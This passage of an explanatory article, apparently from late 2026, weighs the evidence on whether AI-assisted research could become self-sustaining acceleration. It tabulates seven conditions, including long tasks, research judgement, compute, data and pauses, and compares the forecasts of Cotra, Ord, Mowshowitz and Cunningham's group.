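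Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, AI research can speed up only as fast as somebody can supply good examples and training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. AI systems could help build these environments, most easily in mathematics and programming, where a program can score the answer. The acceleration might therefore be confined to such areas.

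Finally, people could decide to stop or slow down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. METR was assessing Anthropic at the time, and METR's later data still show the faster pace. Cunningham and colleagues add that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so politics could restrict compute even without an agreement to pause.

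The table shows the seven conditions as they stood in November 2026. An asterisk marks a laboratory's figure or statement about its own work, and a dagger marks an outside analysis that relies heavily on a laboratory's data. Several thresholds are judgements, because no source gives an agreed number.

| Condition and threshold | Best evidence that it holds | Best evidence that it does not | Possible substitute |
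|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks: agents finish most tasks that take a person weeks | Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours rose from 13 to 35% between March and October 2026* | About two thirds of those tasks still did not succeed unaided in October 2026* | People who check and repair the work |
| Judgement: experts accept research that AI chose and carried out | Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than people 64% of the time, April 2026* | Four attempts at autonomous research showed weaknesses in taste and execution, January 2026; people still supplied most central ideas, November 2026* | People who choose among AI's suggestions, or testing many more ideas |
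| Returns: one index point adds about 15% to research effort | Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, October 2026† | Cunningham and colleagues estimate 9%, September 2026† | None for self-sustaining acceleration; more staff and chips for ordinary progress |
| Compute: discovery keeps speeding up when compute for experiments does not grow | METR saw no major limit for the next 12 months, October 2026† | Experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Smaller or better-chosen experiments |
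| Data: enough reliably scored tasks in every area that has to improve | METR saw no major limit for the next 12 months, October 2026† | Measured gains are mostly on tasks that are easy to check, October 2026† | Methods that learn from fewer examples |
| Short cycle: the interval between generations keeps shrinking | Three Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026† | Nobody has shown that each model helped to design the next | Improvements that need no new training run |
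| No pause: no halt binds all the leading developers | Anthropic's faster pace continued after Amodei's appeal, October 2026† | Four companies favoured slowing down, September 2026* | A developer that ignores the pause |

People can substitute for the first two conditions if the outcome is acceleration, but not if it is research without people. The short cycle is necessary only for an explosion in the strict sense. The returns condition has no substitute, because it nearly restates what self-sustaining acceleration means, and it also has the weakest measurements. METR's findings on compute and data call for caution too, because METR said its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details.

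### What each side thinks is missing

Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck. Cotra likewise expects AI to speed up researchers more and more, and writes that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July, before METR's assessment, that self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. McCandlish agrees with METR that the pace could increase further, but also reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

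Cotra and Ord are partly talking about different outcomes. A doubling of progress on checkable tasks supports Cotra's claim about speed but does not refute Ord's claim about the shape of the curve. The next table lists what each side regards as the binding constraint and what should change it by late 2027.

| View | Binding constraint | Observation that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Mowshowitz | None that they can see among the technical conditions | Models keep improving, but Anthropic's pace levels off or falls back |
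| Cunningham and colleagues | Better models do not yet raise research effort enough | Controlled measurements show a gain well above 15% per index point |
| Ord | The time each generation takes | Intervals keep shrinking, and each model does much of the work on the next |
| OpenAI researchers who say agents lack taste | Research judgement | Outside experts accept papers for which AI chose the question |
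| Researchers who stress compute | Chips for experiments | Discovery speeds up at a company whose supply of chips grows slowly |

Published probabilities do not resolve the disagreement, because they concern different events. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor. Neither event is the same as self-sustaining acceleration.

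The conditions do not support a more precise forecast. AI already helps human researchers substantially at one company, but the evidence that it can do research unaided is well short of the threshold, and the number that determines whether acceleration would sustain itself is too uncertain to tell which side of its threshold it is on. Multiplying seven separate probabilities would also be a mistake, because the conditions are probably not independent. For example, a model with better judgement would probably choose better experiments, build better training tasks and need less compute for each discovery.

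Some of the missing evidence may arrive soon. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company, though they will study alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not the speed of research. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. The most direct test would be to give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and compare their progress. Because that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
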